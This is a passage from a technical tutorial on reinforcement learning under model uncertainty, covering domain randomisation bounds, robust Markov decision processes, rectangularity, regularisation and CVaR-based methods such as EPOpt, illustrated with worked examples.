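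A gap of $\sqrt H$ means that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. But the bound is weak for episodes of ordinary length. With $M$ simulators, it is proportional to $D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$. For $M=100$ and $D=1$, ignoring the unknown constant, this falls below the trivial bound of $H$ only when an episode has more than about 20 million steps. The theory explains why the method can work without any real data, but it doesn't predict how well a particular robot will do.

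### The idea behind the proof

Nobody knows in detail how the best policy for a latent MDP behaves, so Chen and colleagues compare it with a simpler policy that they can analyse. Suppose this base policy has a gap of at most $C$ in every simulator. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is at most $C$ too. No gap can be negative, and the real environment makes up one $M$th of the average. If $g_i(\pi)$ is the gap of policy $\pi$ in simulator $i$, and $*$ marks the real one, then

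$$\frac1M\,g_*(\pi_{\text{trained}})\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_i g_i(\pi_{\text{trained}})\;\le\;\frac1M\sum_i g_i(\pi_{\text{base}})\;\le\;C,$$

and the gap in the real environment is at most $MC$. In the road example, probing can serve as the base policy. It loses 1 on either surface, so $C=1$, and with two simulators the trained policy can lose at most 2.

The remaining step is to find a good base policy. If the simulators differ clearly, the base policy visits the states and actions where they differ, eliminates simulators until one remains, and then acts optimally for that one. Otherwise, the base policy is a learning algorithm that explores optimistically, and Chen and colleagues take $C$ from a bound on the reward it loses while learning.

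If the draw is not uniform, the bound becomes $C/p$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing the real environment. A designer who makes only 10% of the simulated roads icy therefore gets a bound of 10 for an icy road. The agent takes the short road and loses 6 when it is icy.

With infinitely many simulators, the probability of drawing exactly the real one is usually zero. Chen and colleagues instead use the probability of drawing a simulator close to it, and assume that the trained policy performs similarly in all such simulators. They show that without this assumption, the gap can again be proportional to $H$.

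### When reality is outside the simulator's range

All these bounds assume that some combination of settings reproduces the real environment exactly. Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, explain why this is doubtful for a walking robot. They show that changing a simulator's settings has the same effect as adding a state-dependent torque at each joint, but the simulator's equations limit which torques can arise this way. For example, a simplified motor model cannot reproduce some of the friction in real gears, whatever values the designer draws.

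Cha and colleagues therefore replace the usual randomisation with a small neural network that takes the robot's state as input and outputs extra torques up to a fixed limit. The network gets new random weights at the start of each episode. Policies trained this way controlled TOCABI, a humanoid robot 180 cm tall, without further training, and Cha and colleagues report that they were more robust than policies trained with existing methods. The designer still chooses the distribution over simulators by setting the torque limit and the distribution of the weights. The method covers a wider variety of errors than the usual randomisation, but torques from a random network may rarely resemble those of a real gearbox.

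Even a small mismatch between the simulators and reality can matter when the agent must obey a strict limit. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which the agent must keep its expected cost within a safety budget. The more rewarding of two actions stays within the budget in every simulator but exceeds it in reality. The agent learns to choose that action under any training distribution over these simulators, even if they are all arbitrarily close to the real environment. The overshoot shrinks as the simulators become more accurate, so the example matters most when any overshoot is unacceptable.

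### Choosing the ranges

The real system may lie outside the ranges if they are too narrow, but ranges that are too wide force the agent to handle conditions that will never occur. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that the agent may then favour actions that are safe across the whole range and move cautiously even on the robot the designer expected. Drawing each setting independently can also produce combinations that no real robot has.

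After choosing a range for a parameter, the designer must still choose how probable the values within it are. *Physical AI* (2026) points out that including the true value is of little use if the distribution gives almost no probability to values near it. A uniform distribution doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on which quantity the designer draws uniformly. Suppose tyre friction lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Drawing friction uniformly puts it below 0.2 in 12.5% of episodes. Braking distance is inversely proportional to friction, and drawing braking distance uniformly over the corresponding range puts friction below 0.2 in 56% of episodes.

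The number of settings matters too. If an episode resembles reality only when each of ten independent settings falls in the right eighth of its range, only about one episode in a billion does. The bound for infinitely many simulators divides by this kind of probability, so adding settings can make the guarantee useless. In practice, some settings hardly affect the best action, so the guarantee need not weaken this much.

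### An experiment on width

Rizvi and Tomar tested how wide the distribution should be, and whether a wide distribution can replace measuring the real system. The agent had to control a pendulum, and a second simulator stood in for the real robot. The pendulum in that simulator had a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, which the agent was not told. The designer initially guessed 1.0 for both.

In each run, the researchers collected between 0 and 50 trial episodes from the "real" pendulum by applying random torques, and used noisy measurements from them to estimate its mass and length. They then trained an agent for 75,000 steps on masses and lengths drawn uniformly from a band around the estimates, which ranged from zero to 50% on either side. When there were no trial episodes, they used the initial guess as the estimate. Returns in this task are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

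| Trial episodes | Training distribution | Average return on the "real" pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess only | −771 |
| 0 | Up to 50% either side of the guess | −764 |
| 0 | Everything from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 10 | Estimate only | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate only | −337 |
| 50 | Up to 50% either side of the estimate | about −516 |

The band around the initial guess ends at 1.5, so it never includes the true mass. The distribution from 0.3 to 3.0 includes both true values, but its results were not statistically significantly better. Only about 1.6% of its draws are within 10% of both values. Ten trial episodes more than halved the return's distance from zero. With any real data, training on the estimate alone was best, and even a 20% band lowered the return by 18 to 35.

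This did not require very accurate estimates. Their average distance from the true values was still 0.64 after 50 episodes, compared with 1.12 for the initial guess. Perhaps different combinations of mass and length require similar control, though the experiment did not test this.

The effect of widening the band also depended on how far the initial guess was from the truth. For an agent without real data, widening helped when Rizvi and Tomar moved the hidden values further from the guess, to 2.5 and 2.0, but hurt when they moved them closer.

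This clearly shows that it is not enough for the distribution to include the real system, but the setting favours measurement because only two values were unknown and the equations used to estimate them were exactly right. Rizvi and Tomar expect wide randomisation to be more useful when the simulator is wrong, and cite earlier work in which applying random forces to the robot did about as well as adapting to it online. The wide distributions may also have needed more training. The paper describes a standard agent and does not mention memory, so the experiment provides little evidence about the agents in Chen and colleagues' theory, which can identify the pendulum as they act.

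### Current practice in robotics

For tasks that need precision, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* similarly recommends measuring the important physics first, then randomising what remains uncertain. It also recommends testing on both the nominal robot and settings left out of training.

Wide ranges can prevent the agent from learning. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that strong randomisation makes training diverge. Its method waits until the agent's success rate is high enough and then widens the ranges gradually, so the agent's progress sets the pace, as in automatic domain randomisation. This lets the agent learn with wide ranges, but its success in simulation is not evidence about which settings are likely in reality.

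Software packages now provide much of the procedure. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a robot trained with the standard randomisation in Isaac Lab, a robotics simulator. Varying the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit and did not improve real-world success. In simulation, policies trained with and without randomisation performed about equally well, although those trained without it were slightly slower. Tests in simulation cannot show how much randomisation helps on the real robot.

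The same paper shows how software defaults can shape the prior. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, cannot be lower than dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. The standard procedure draws both independently and, if the dynamic value is higher, lowers it to match the static one. If both have the same range, half of all episodes have exactly equal values, which the designer probably didn't intend. The bicycle paper instead draws dynamic friction first, then static friction from the values above it.

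### Fitting the distribution to logged data

Some methods adjust the distribution between rounds of training by running the robot again, which takes time and can be unsafe. Offline domain randomisation uses data that already exists, such as logs from an older controller. Fickinger and colleagues study a version that fits a normal distribution $p_\phi$, with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, to the simulator's settings. The log contains $N$ transitions, each with a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$ and a next state $s_i'$. The fit maximises

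$$\sum_{i=1}^N\log\mathbb E_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\bigl[P_\xi(s_i,a_i,s_i')\bigr],$$

the log-likelihood of the recorded next states. To estimate it, an algorithm called DROPO draws several settings from the current distribution, puts each simulator in the recorded state, applies the recorded action and compares the results with what really happened. It then adjusts $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ and repeats. After the fit, the agent trains on the fitted distribution as in ordinary domain randomisation.

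Fickinger and colleagues prove that this estimate is consistent: as the log grows, the mean converges to the true settings and the covariance to zero. The main assumptions are that:

- the true settings lie inside a known, bounded region;
- the transition probabilities vary continuously with the settings;
- every recorded transition has a probability above some minimum under every candidate distribution;
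- no other distribution over settings predicts the same transitions as the true settings do.

The last condition, identifiability, can fail in simple cases. Suppose a wheel slips with probability 0.2 on one simulated floor, 0.4 on another and 0.6 on a third, and the real floor is the one with 0.4. An equal mixture of the other two also predicts slipping 40% of the time. The formula gives the same result for both explanations because it averages over the settings separately for each transition, as though the floor could change at every step. A Bayesian who assumed one floor for the whole log would settle on the right one. The fitted spread is therefore not a direct measure of how unsure the designer should be. The log also has to include situations in which the settings make a difference. If the robot never braked, for example, the log contains no information about braking.

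By the same argument as before, if the fitted distribution gives the real simulator a probability of at least $\alpha$, the simulation-to-reality gap is at most $C/\alpha$, compared with $MC$ for a uniform draw. With 100 simulators and $\alpha=1/2$, the bound falls from $100C$ to $2C$. For simulators that may be near-duplicates, the bound falls from order $\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$ to order $\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$. In the earlier calculation with 100 simulators, this bound becomes informative at about 5,000 steps instead of 20 million.

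When $\alpha$ is close to 1, a different comparison gives a better bound. The best policy for the real simulator loses nothing there and at most $H$ in any other, so the trained policy's gap is at most $(1-\alpha)H/\alpha$. This bound goes to zero as the fit improves. The agent is then training in essentially one simulator, and offline domain randomisation amounts to measuring the real environment. The theorems guarantee that enough data will achieve any $\alpha$ below 1, but they do not give the amount needed.

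With little data, the fitted distribution can become too narrow while its mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore propose E-DROPO, which adds an entropy bonus to keep the distribution wider. They tested it on a simulated robot arm with four unknown masses. With 20 recorded trajectories, the distance between the estimated and true masses was 1.44 kg for E-DROPO and 6.19 kg for DROPO. With 40, the distances were 2.28 kg and 3.35 kg.

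These results are weak evidence for the method. Each true mass lies exactly in the middle of the range the algorithms searched, so guessing the midpoints without any data would have given zero error. E-DROPO's error also grew with more data. The experiment measured only the error in the masses, so it doesn't show whether an agent trained on the wider distribution performs better on the real system.

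## Robust Markov decision processes: planning for the worst model in a set

A designer with little data may not trust any distribution over environments, whether chosen or fitted. A robust Markov decision process requires only a set of possible transition models, called the uncertainty set, and doesn't require a probability for each model. The agent maximises the return it can guarantee under every model in the set. Satia and Lave studied this problem in 1973. Much of the later theory builds on two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

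### The worst-case objective

If $\mathcal P$ is the uncertainty set and $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under model $P$, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\;R(\pi,P).$$

Taking the minimum finds the worst model for a given policy, and taking the maximum finds the policy with the best worst case. Grand-Clément describes this as a game in which the agent first commits to a policy and an adversary then picks the model that gives that policy the lowest return. The adversary is only a way to describe the calculation, so a designer can use this formulation without believing that the world is hostile.

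In the road example, the set contains two models, one with a dry road and one with an icy road. The worst return is 0 for the short road, 6 for the long road and 5 for probing, so the robust agent takes the long road. The calculation does not use the chance of ice, so the agent makes the same choice whether ice forms on half of all mornings or on one in a million. If 30% of mornings are icy, the agent misses out on the average return of 7.8 that it would get from probing.

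The designer's main decision is therefore which environments to include in the set. The designer must either include an unlikely environment or leave it out, whereas a prior could give it a small weight.

### The robust Bellman equation

Suppose the adversary may choose the transition probabilities separately for each state and action, from a set $\mathcal P_{s,a}$. The best guaranteed return from state $s$ then satisfies

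$$V(s)=\max_a\;\min_{p\in\mathcal P_{s,a}}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\bigl[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\bigr].$$

This equation can be derived by first fixing the agent's policy, so that only the adversary makes choices. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP with the same states, where its actions are the permitted transition probabilities and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The Bellman equation for this MDP gives the worst-case value of the policy. The maximum is added by letting the agent pick the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

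For example, an action might lead to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and a state worth 0 with probability 0.1. Ignoring discounting and immediate rewards, its expected value is 9. If the set contains every distribution within a total-variation distance of 0.1 from this one, the adversary can move up to 0.1 of the probability from one outcome to the other. It changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which lowers the expected value to 8. An alternative with a guaranteed value of 8.5 is therefore worse than this action in the nominal calculation but better in the robust one.

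Robust value iteration repeats this update for every state until the values settle. If two sets of value estimates differ by at most $d$ in any state, their updates for any particular action and transition probabilities differ by at most $\gamma d$. Taking the minimum over probabilities and then the maximum over actions cannot increase that bound. The update is therefore a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest difference between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. This implies that there is only one solution and that the iteration converges to it from any starting point. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 updates reduce the initial error by at least 99%.

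The solution also protects against an adversary that changes its choice from step to step in response to what has happened. *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wang and Atia, 2026) recalls this result and then studies the problem without discounting, when the objective is the long-run average reward per step. In one of its examples, a state with no reward leads with probability $\varepsilon$ per step to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever. The long-run average is 1 for every positive $\varepsilon$ but 0 when $\varepsilon=0$, so the worst-case average depends on whether the uncertainty set includes zero. The paper's version of the Bellman equation compares long-run averages first and uses the rewards collected along the way only to break ties.

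### Two forms of rectangularity

The derivation above assumed (s,a)-rectangularity, which lets the adversary choose separately for each state-action pair. Iyengar proved his results under this assumption, as did Nilim and El Ghaoui. Wiesemann and colleagues (2013) studied a weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, under which the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

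The three-state example from the first section shows the difference. Action $a_1$ leads to the good state with probability $p$, and action $a_2$ does so with probability $1-p$. Suppose the designer knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.8. With $\gamma=0.9$, the returns of three policies are:

| Policy | Return if $p=0.3$ | Return if $p=0.8$ | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_1$ | 1.42 | 3.79 | 1.42 |
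| Always $a_2$ | 3.32 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Each action half the time | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

Both actions depend on the same $p$, so no value of $p$ is bad for both. If the agent chooses each action with equal probability, it reaches the good state half the time whatever $p$ is. An (s,a)-rectangular set lets the adversary choose the success probability of each action separately. It can give $a_1$ a probability of 0.3 and $a_2$ one of 0.2, so the agent does best to choose $a_1$ every time, for a guaranteed return of 1.42.

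This can also be explained by when the adversary moves. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, the adversary in effect chooses after seeing the agent's action, so randomising doesn't help the agent, and some deterministic policy is always optimal. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary chooses before the action is drawn, so the agent may need to randomise. If $k$ numbers describe the uncertainty in a state, the agent never needs to randomise over more than $k+1$ actions there. With one unknown number, as in the table, two actions are enough. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, as in Grand-Clément's example with two states, a discount factor of 1/2 and whole-number rewards, where the agent should choose one action with probability $\sqrt3-1\approx0.73$.

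Memory can help too, unless the set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. Suppose $p$ can only be 0 or 1. The best memoryless policy again tosses a coin and guarantees 2.37. An agent with memory can toss the coin once, see whether it reached the good state, and know from then on which action works, which guarantees 4.29. If the designer adds all the values between 0 and 1, the set becomes convex and memory no longer helps, because when $p=0.5$ there is nothing useful to learn. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that for convex s-rectangular sets, some memoryless policy is always optimal.

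### Why the general problem is hard

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

Grand-Clément proves this with an argument adapted from Goh and colleagues. The argument uses a map of $n$ towns connected by one-way roads. The agent has no choices. It starts in its home town and gets a reward of 1 at each step it spends there. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road, but its choices at different towns are linked because the probabilities on the roads into each town must sum to 1, as must those on the roads out of it. Under this constraint, the average time between visits home is at most $n$ steps. The lowest return this limit allows is $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, and the adversary achieves it only if the agent comes home exactly once every $n$ steps, which requires a round trip that visits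 every town once. Computing the worst case therefore determines whether the map has such a trip, which is an NP-hard problem.

In a rectangular problem, the adversary can make the worst choice in each state without limiting its choices in other states. Here, sending more probability into one town leaves less for the others, so a planner can't compute the worst case one state at a time.

Grand-Clément also proves a converse for convex uncertainty sets. If the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for every reward function, starting distribution and discount factor, the set must be s-rectangular.

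### What rectangularity costs

Suppose a route with a return of 10 crosses two bridges, and each icy bridge reduces the return by 3. The designer knows that exactly one bridge is icy, so the route returns 7 whichever one it is. A rectangular set cannot encode "exactly one", because it lets the adversary choose the condition of each bridge separately. The adversary makes both icy, and the worst case falls to $10-3-3=4$. If another route returns 6, the agent wrongly takes it and loses 1 by guarding against a case that cannot happen.

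The error grows with the number of linked states. If a route worth 40 crosses ten bridges and only one of them is icy, the true return is 37, but the rectangular worst case is 10.

The agent also can't use what it learns in one state to predict what will happen in another. A driver who knows that only one bridge is icy can relax after sliding across the first. An agent planning with the rectangular set still prepares for ice on the second bridge, and might leave the route to avoid it. This matters for generalisation because contextual MDPs also link states. Friction, for example, has the same value everywhere the robot walks. If a rectangular set replaces the range of friction values, friction can change from one step to the next, and the agent plans for the worst value at each step.

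### Sets that link states and stay tractable

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, assume that a few shared factors determine all the transition probabilities. Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and each state and action has its own fixed mixture of factors:

$$P(s,a,\cdot)=\sum_i u^i_{s,a}\,w_i.$$

The adversary chooses each factor separately from its own set $\mathcal W_i$, a condition called r-rectangularity. A change to one factor affects every state that uses it. If the rewards depend only on the state and the action, the Bellman equation becomes

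$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_i u^i_{s,a}\min_{w_i\in\mathcal W_i}\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')\Bigr].$$

A planner has to solve only one minimisation per factor, and Goyal and Grand-Clement prove that some deterministic memoryless policy is optimal. Their result is consistent with the converse above, which also covers rewards that depend on the next state.

In the two numerical examples, the policy for the factor model did better than one for an s-rectangular set, both in the nominal model and in empirical tests. The equation shows that the same version of a factor is worst for every state that uses it, so letting each state have its own version would not change the result. This suggests that the factor model's set is less pessimistic because it limits the transition probabilities in each state to mixtures of a few factors, not because it links the states. By the same reasoning, a factor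 model would not help with the bridges.

A different approach, which Mannor and colleagues call "lightning does not strike twice", limits how often the adversary may deviate from the nominal model. If the bridges are dry in the nominal model and the adversary may make at most one icy, the worst case is 7 and the agent takes the right route. When the agent can see each deviation, a planner can add the number of remaining deviations to the state and solve the problem step by step. For a limit of $k$ deviations, this multiplies the number of states by $k+1$. In 2016 the same group generalised the idea to k-rectangular sets, in which past events can affect the adversary's later options in only a limited number of ways.

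### Choosing the shape and size of the set

In practice, designers usually start from an estimated distribution $\hat p$ for each state and action, and include everything within some distance of it. The common distances treat unlikely outcomes very differently. Three of them compare probabilities directly:

- total variation, $\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|p(s')-\hat p(s')|$;
- chi-square divergence, $\sum_{s'}(p(s')-\hat p(s'))^2/\hat p(s')$;
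- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_{s'}p(s')\ln\bigl(p(s')/\hat p(s')\bigr)$.

To compare them, take the example with one next state worth 10 and another worth 0, and choose the three radii so that each lowers the expected value from 9 to 8 when the good state has a nominal probability of 0.9. Keeping the same radii for other nominal probabilities gives these worst-case values:

| Nominal probability of the good state | Nominal value | Total variation, radius 0.1 | Chi-square, radius 0.111 | KL, radius 0.044 |
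|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 3.33 | 3.52 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 9.57 | 9.48 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The total variation penalty is 1 in every row. In general, it equals the radius times the difference between the best and worst next-state values, provided the best state's probability is at least the radius. The chi-square penalty is the square root of the product of the radius and the variance of the next state's value, as long as no probability reaches zero, so it is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. The KL penalty behaves similarly.

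The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that chi-square and KL sets never allow an outcome whose nominal probability is zero. This is an advantage when the outcome is physically impossible, since a total-variation set may include models in which a robot jumps across the room. But if the outcome is possible and merely missing from the data, the agent has no protection against it.

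Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far apart the states are. It measures the least total movement, probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution into the other. If the two states in the example are one metre apart, a radius of 0.1 metres again lowers the value from 9 to 8, but if they are five metres apart, the adversary can move only 0.02 of the probability, and the value falls to 8.8. A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that the nominal model rules out, provided they are close to likely ones. Wasserstein sets suit robots with continuous positions, because it is easier for a designer to say that the model's predictions may be two centimetres off than to say how far the probabilities may be wrong.

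If the only uncertainty comes from limited data, the designer can use statistics to choose the radius. Grand-Clément suggests making it smaller for transitions with more observations. With two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality implies that 185 observations are enough to be 95% confident that the true probability is within 0.1 of the estimate. Halving the radius to 0.05 takes 738 observations. Being 95% confident about 100 state–action pairs at once, with a radius of 0.1, takes 415 observations of each pair.

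If the set contains the true model with 95% probability, the policy's real return is at least the computed worst case with at least 95% probability. But this guarantee covers only sampling error. For example, thousands of trips recorded in summer produce a narrow set around the summer probabilities, and that set may not contain any model of a winter road.

### Robustness as regularisation

At first sight, robust planning is much slower than ordinary planning, because every update contains an inner minimisation. For many sets, this minimisation has a simple formula. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, limit the size of the change in the transition probabilities by a norm. When the limit $\beta$ applies to the sum of the absolute changes, which is twice the total variation, the (s,a)-rectangular equation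 becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\hat P(s,a,s')V(s')-\gamma\beta\,\tfrac12\bigl(\max V-\min V\bigr)\Bigr].$$

In the earlier example, $\beta=0.2$ and half the difference in values is 5, so the penalty before discounting is 1 and the value falls from 9 to 8. Apart from this penalty, the update is the ordinary Bellman equation. In each round of updates, the planner computes the spread of the values once and subtracts a multiple of it for each state and action. The multiple is the same for all of them unless the radii differ. Kumar and colleagues show that planning with sets of this kind takes the same computing time as planning in ordinary MDPs, up to logarithmic factors. The formula assumes that the radius is small enough to keep every probability between 0 and 1.

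Regularisation subtracts a penalty from an objective so that the solution depends less on the details of the data. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) show in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that regularising a policy is equivalent to planning for uncertain rewards. Suppose two actions have an estimated reward of 1 each, and an adversary may change the pair of rewards by a total (Euclidean) distance of 0.2. If the agent always picks the same action, the adversary can lower that action's reward by the full 0.2, to 0.8. If the agent picks each action half the time, the adversary has to split the change between them and can lower the expected reward only to 0.86. The worst-case loss is always 0.2 times the length of the vector of action probabilities, which is smallest when the probabilities are equal. An agent trained with this loss as its penalty therefore maximises its worst-case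 reward, even if the designer added the penalty only to encourage exploration.

The equivalence has a limit, because a penalty that depends only on the policy protects against wrong rewards but not, in general, against wrong transitions. For uncertain transitions, the penalty must also depend on the values of the states, because a changed transition does more damage when some states are much worse than others. Derman and colleagues therefore penalise both the policy and the value function, hence the name "twice regularized". They also extend the method to agents that learn from experience without a model, including agents that use deep networks.

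Kumar and colleagues found a flaw in an earlier version of this work, which did not require the changes in the transition probabilities to sum to zero. The adversary could therefore remove probability from one state without adding it to another. If every next state is worth 10, for example, moving probability between them cannot hurt the agent, and the formula above gives a penalty of zero. Without the sum-to-zero condition, the adversary can remove 0.2 of the probability and lower the value by 2.

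For s-rectangular sets, Kumar and colleagues also describe the optimal policy. It excludes actions whose value is below a threshold and randomises among the rest, generally giving more probability to the better ones. The softmax policies common in deep reinforcement learning also favour better actions, but give every action some probability, even useless ones.

### Approximating the adversary in deep reinforcement learning

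A robot has too many states for a planner to solve the minimisation in each one. Deep reinforcement learning methods replace the exact adversary with one that searches for harmful changes. In 2017, Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which a second network learns to push a simulated body with forces of limited strength. Its reward is the negative of the agent's. The two networks take turns training, each while the other stays fixed. After training, the agents coped better with changes to the body's mass and friction than agents trained without an adversary.

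A learned adversary does not guarantee a worst-case return. The worst case is the minimum over the whole set, so the return against any one adversary is at least that high and usually higher. If the adversary is poorly trained, the agent looks more robust than it is.

Later methods differ mainly in what the adversary may change. Some let it alter the simulator, and others let it interfere with the agent's actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of the environment from data, and the adversary can perturb this model's predictions without changing the simulator. Queeney and colleagues (2024) and Herremans and colleagues (2025) used this approach. Adversarial training can be unstable and can lower performance in the nominal environment. The designer also has to fix the uncertainty set before training starts.

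Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid these problems by adding the adversary only after training. They start with an agent that has already learned a policy, a value function and several models of the environment in ordinary training. At every step of actual use, the agent plans as follows:

1. Starting from the trained policy, propose several sequences of actions.
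2. Use a learned model to predict the next state for each sequence.
3. Move the predicted state a short distance, within a fixed radius, in the direction that lowers its learned value most. One to three small moves were enough in the experiments.
4. Continue from the altered state. Stop early if the learned models disagree too much about what happens next.
5. Add up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state, and use the totals to improve the choice of action.

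The radius is the size of an uncertainty set based on the distance between states, as with Wasserstein distance. The designer can change the radius at any time without retraining.

Herremans and colleagues ran experiments on two standard simulated tasks, Reacher (a two-joint arm that reaches for a target) and Hopper (a one-legged hopping robot). They trained five agents per method and averaged 20 test episodes for each. In Reacher, they changed the damping and gear ratio of the joints. In Hopper, they followed Pinto and colleagues and changed the torso's mass and the friction. The robust policy's returns fell less than the original policy's in every case, including when two quantities changed at once.

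A comparison with the same planner without step 3 shows how much the adversary contributed. In several tests, the whole improvement came from the adversary, but in Reacher ordinary planning already helped considerably. Without early stopping in Reacher, the agent did worse than the original policy because it planned with predictions from situations the models had never learned. When the hopper's mass changed, radius values from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, while 0.12 lowered the return.

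The method also lacks a worst-case guarantee because, in step 3, the adversary looks for states that are bad according to the ordinary value function, which doesn't account for anything going wrong afterwards. The calculation matches one update of the robust Bellman equation only for one-step plans. Longer plans still improved robustness in Hopper. Herremans and colleagues suggest this is because a state from which the robot is bound to fall is bad under both the ordinary and the robust value functions.

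The agent also prepares for a different kind of change from the one it meets in the tests. The adversary moves each predicted state separately, as a rectangular set allows, whereas a heavier torso changes every step in a related way. Preparing this way still helped in two fairly simple tasks, but a radius that works for a change in mass may not work for other changes.

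## Between the average and the worst case: CVaR and sets of distributions

The robust driver takes the long road no matter how rare ice is, because the worst-case calculation uses no probabilities. The driver who maximises the average return relies completely on the estimate that 30% of mornings are icy. Many designers only partly trust their estimates. They can keep a prior over environments, or the posterior once they have data, and still protect the agent against the worst environments in that distribution or against errors in the distribution itself.

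### The percentile criterion

One option is to ask for a return that the agent will achieve with high probability. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, studied this criterion. If $G_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and the designer wants confidence $1-\alpha$, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_M\bigl[G_M(\pi)\ge y\bigr]\ge 1-\alpha.$$

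At a 90% confidence level, for example, the criterion scores each policy by the 10th percentile of its return over environments. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) explains that this number is useful in practice because, if the guaranteed return is too low, the people responsible can collect more data or choose another strategy before they deploy the policy.

In the road example with 30% ice, the guaranteed returns are:

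| Confidence | Short road | Long road | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or less | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| More than 70% | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The driver takes the short road at confidence levels up to 70% and the long road above that. The driver does not probe at any confidence level, although probing has the highest average return and never returns less than 5.

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) describes the defects behind this result. The criterion ignores returns below the chosen percentile. At 70% confidence, the driver would still take the short road if it returned −1,000 on ice. The criterion also ignores the average, which is why, at higher confidence levels, the driver prefers the long road to probing.

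The criterion is also NP-hard to optimise. The usual workaround is to build an uncertainty set that contains the real model with the required probability and then solve a robust MDP. The resulting guarantee is valid but often very pessimistic. Suppose a route crosses 100 bridges, and the estimated delay at each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one second. Most of the errors cancel out, so with 95% confidence the total delay exceeds the estimate by at most about 16 seconds. A rectangular set that covers all 100 delays at once with 95% probability has to allow more than three seconds for each, so the adversary can add about 330 seconds in total.

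### CVaR over environments

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of environments. It therefore depends on how bad the bad cases are. In the road example, if $\alpha$ is at most 0.3, the worst fraction consists entirely of icy mornings, and the three policies score 0, 6 and 5. If $\alpha$ is larger, the worst fraction contains all the icy mornings and some dry ones:

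$$\text{short road: }\frac{0.3\times0+(\alpha-0.3)\times10}{\alpha}=10-\frac{3}{\alpha},$$

$$\text{probing: }\frac{0.3\times5+(\alpha-0.3)\times9}{\alpha}=9-\frac{1.2}{\alpha}.$$

| $\alpha$ | Short road | Long road | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 7.8 |

Probing has the same CVaR as the long road when $9-1.2/\alpha=6$, which gives $\alpha=0.4$. The driver takes the long road when $\alpha$ is below 0.4 and probes when it is above. At $\alpha=1$, CVaR is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

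CVaR also measures robustness to a wrong prior. Averaging over the worst fraction $\alpha$ gives the same result as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any environment by up to $1/\alpha$, provided the probabilities still sum to one. With $\alpha=0.4$, the adversary can raise the probability of ice from 0.3 to 0.75, the point at which the long road overtakes probing. A designer who uses CVaR is therefore using an ambiguity set, the set of distributions over environments that the adversary can choose from. No distribution in this set gives any probability to an environment whose prior probability is zero, so CVaR gives no protection against a flooded road that the designer left out of the prior.

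### EPOpt

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, brought this criterion to deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm works with a simulator and a distribution over its physical settings, as in domain randomisation:

1. Draw 240 sets of physical settings and run one episode with each.
2. Find the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the episodes from the rest.
3. Discard all episodes above that return. With $\alpha=0.1$, about 24 remain.
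4. Update the policy on the remaining episodes, and repeat.

Training only on the worst episodes from the start was unstable. Policy-gradient methods make the actions in good episodes more likely, and an agent that trains only on its worst episodes has few good ones to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used all the episodes for the first part of training.

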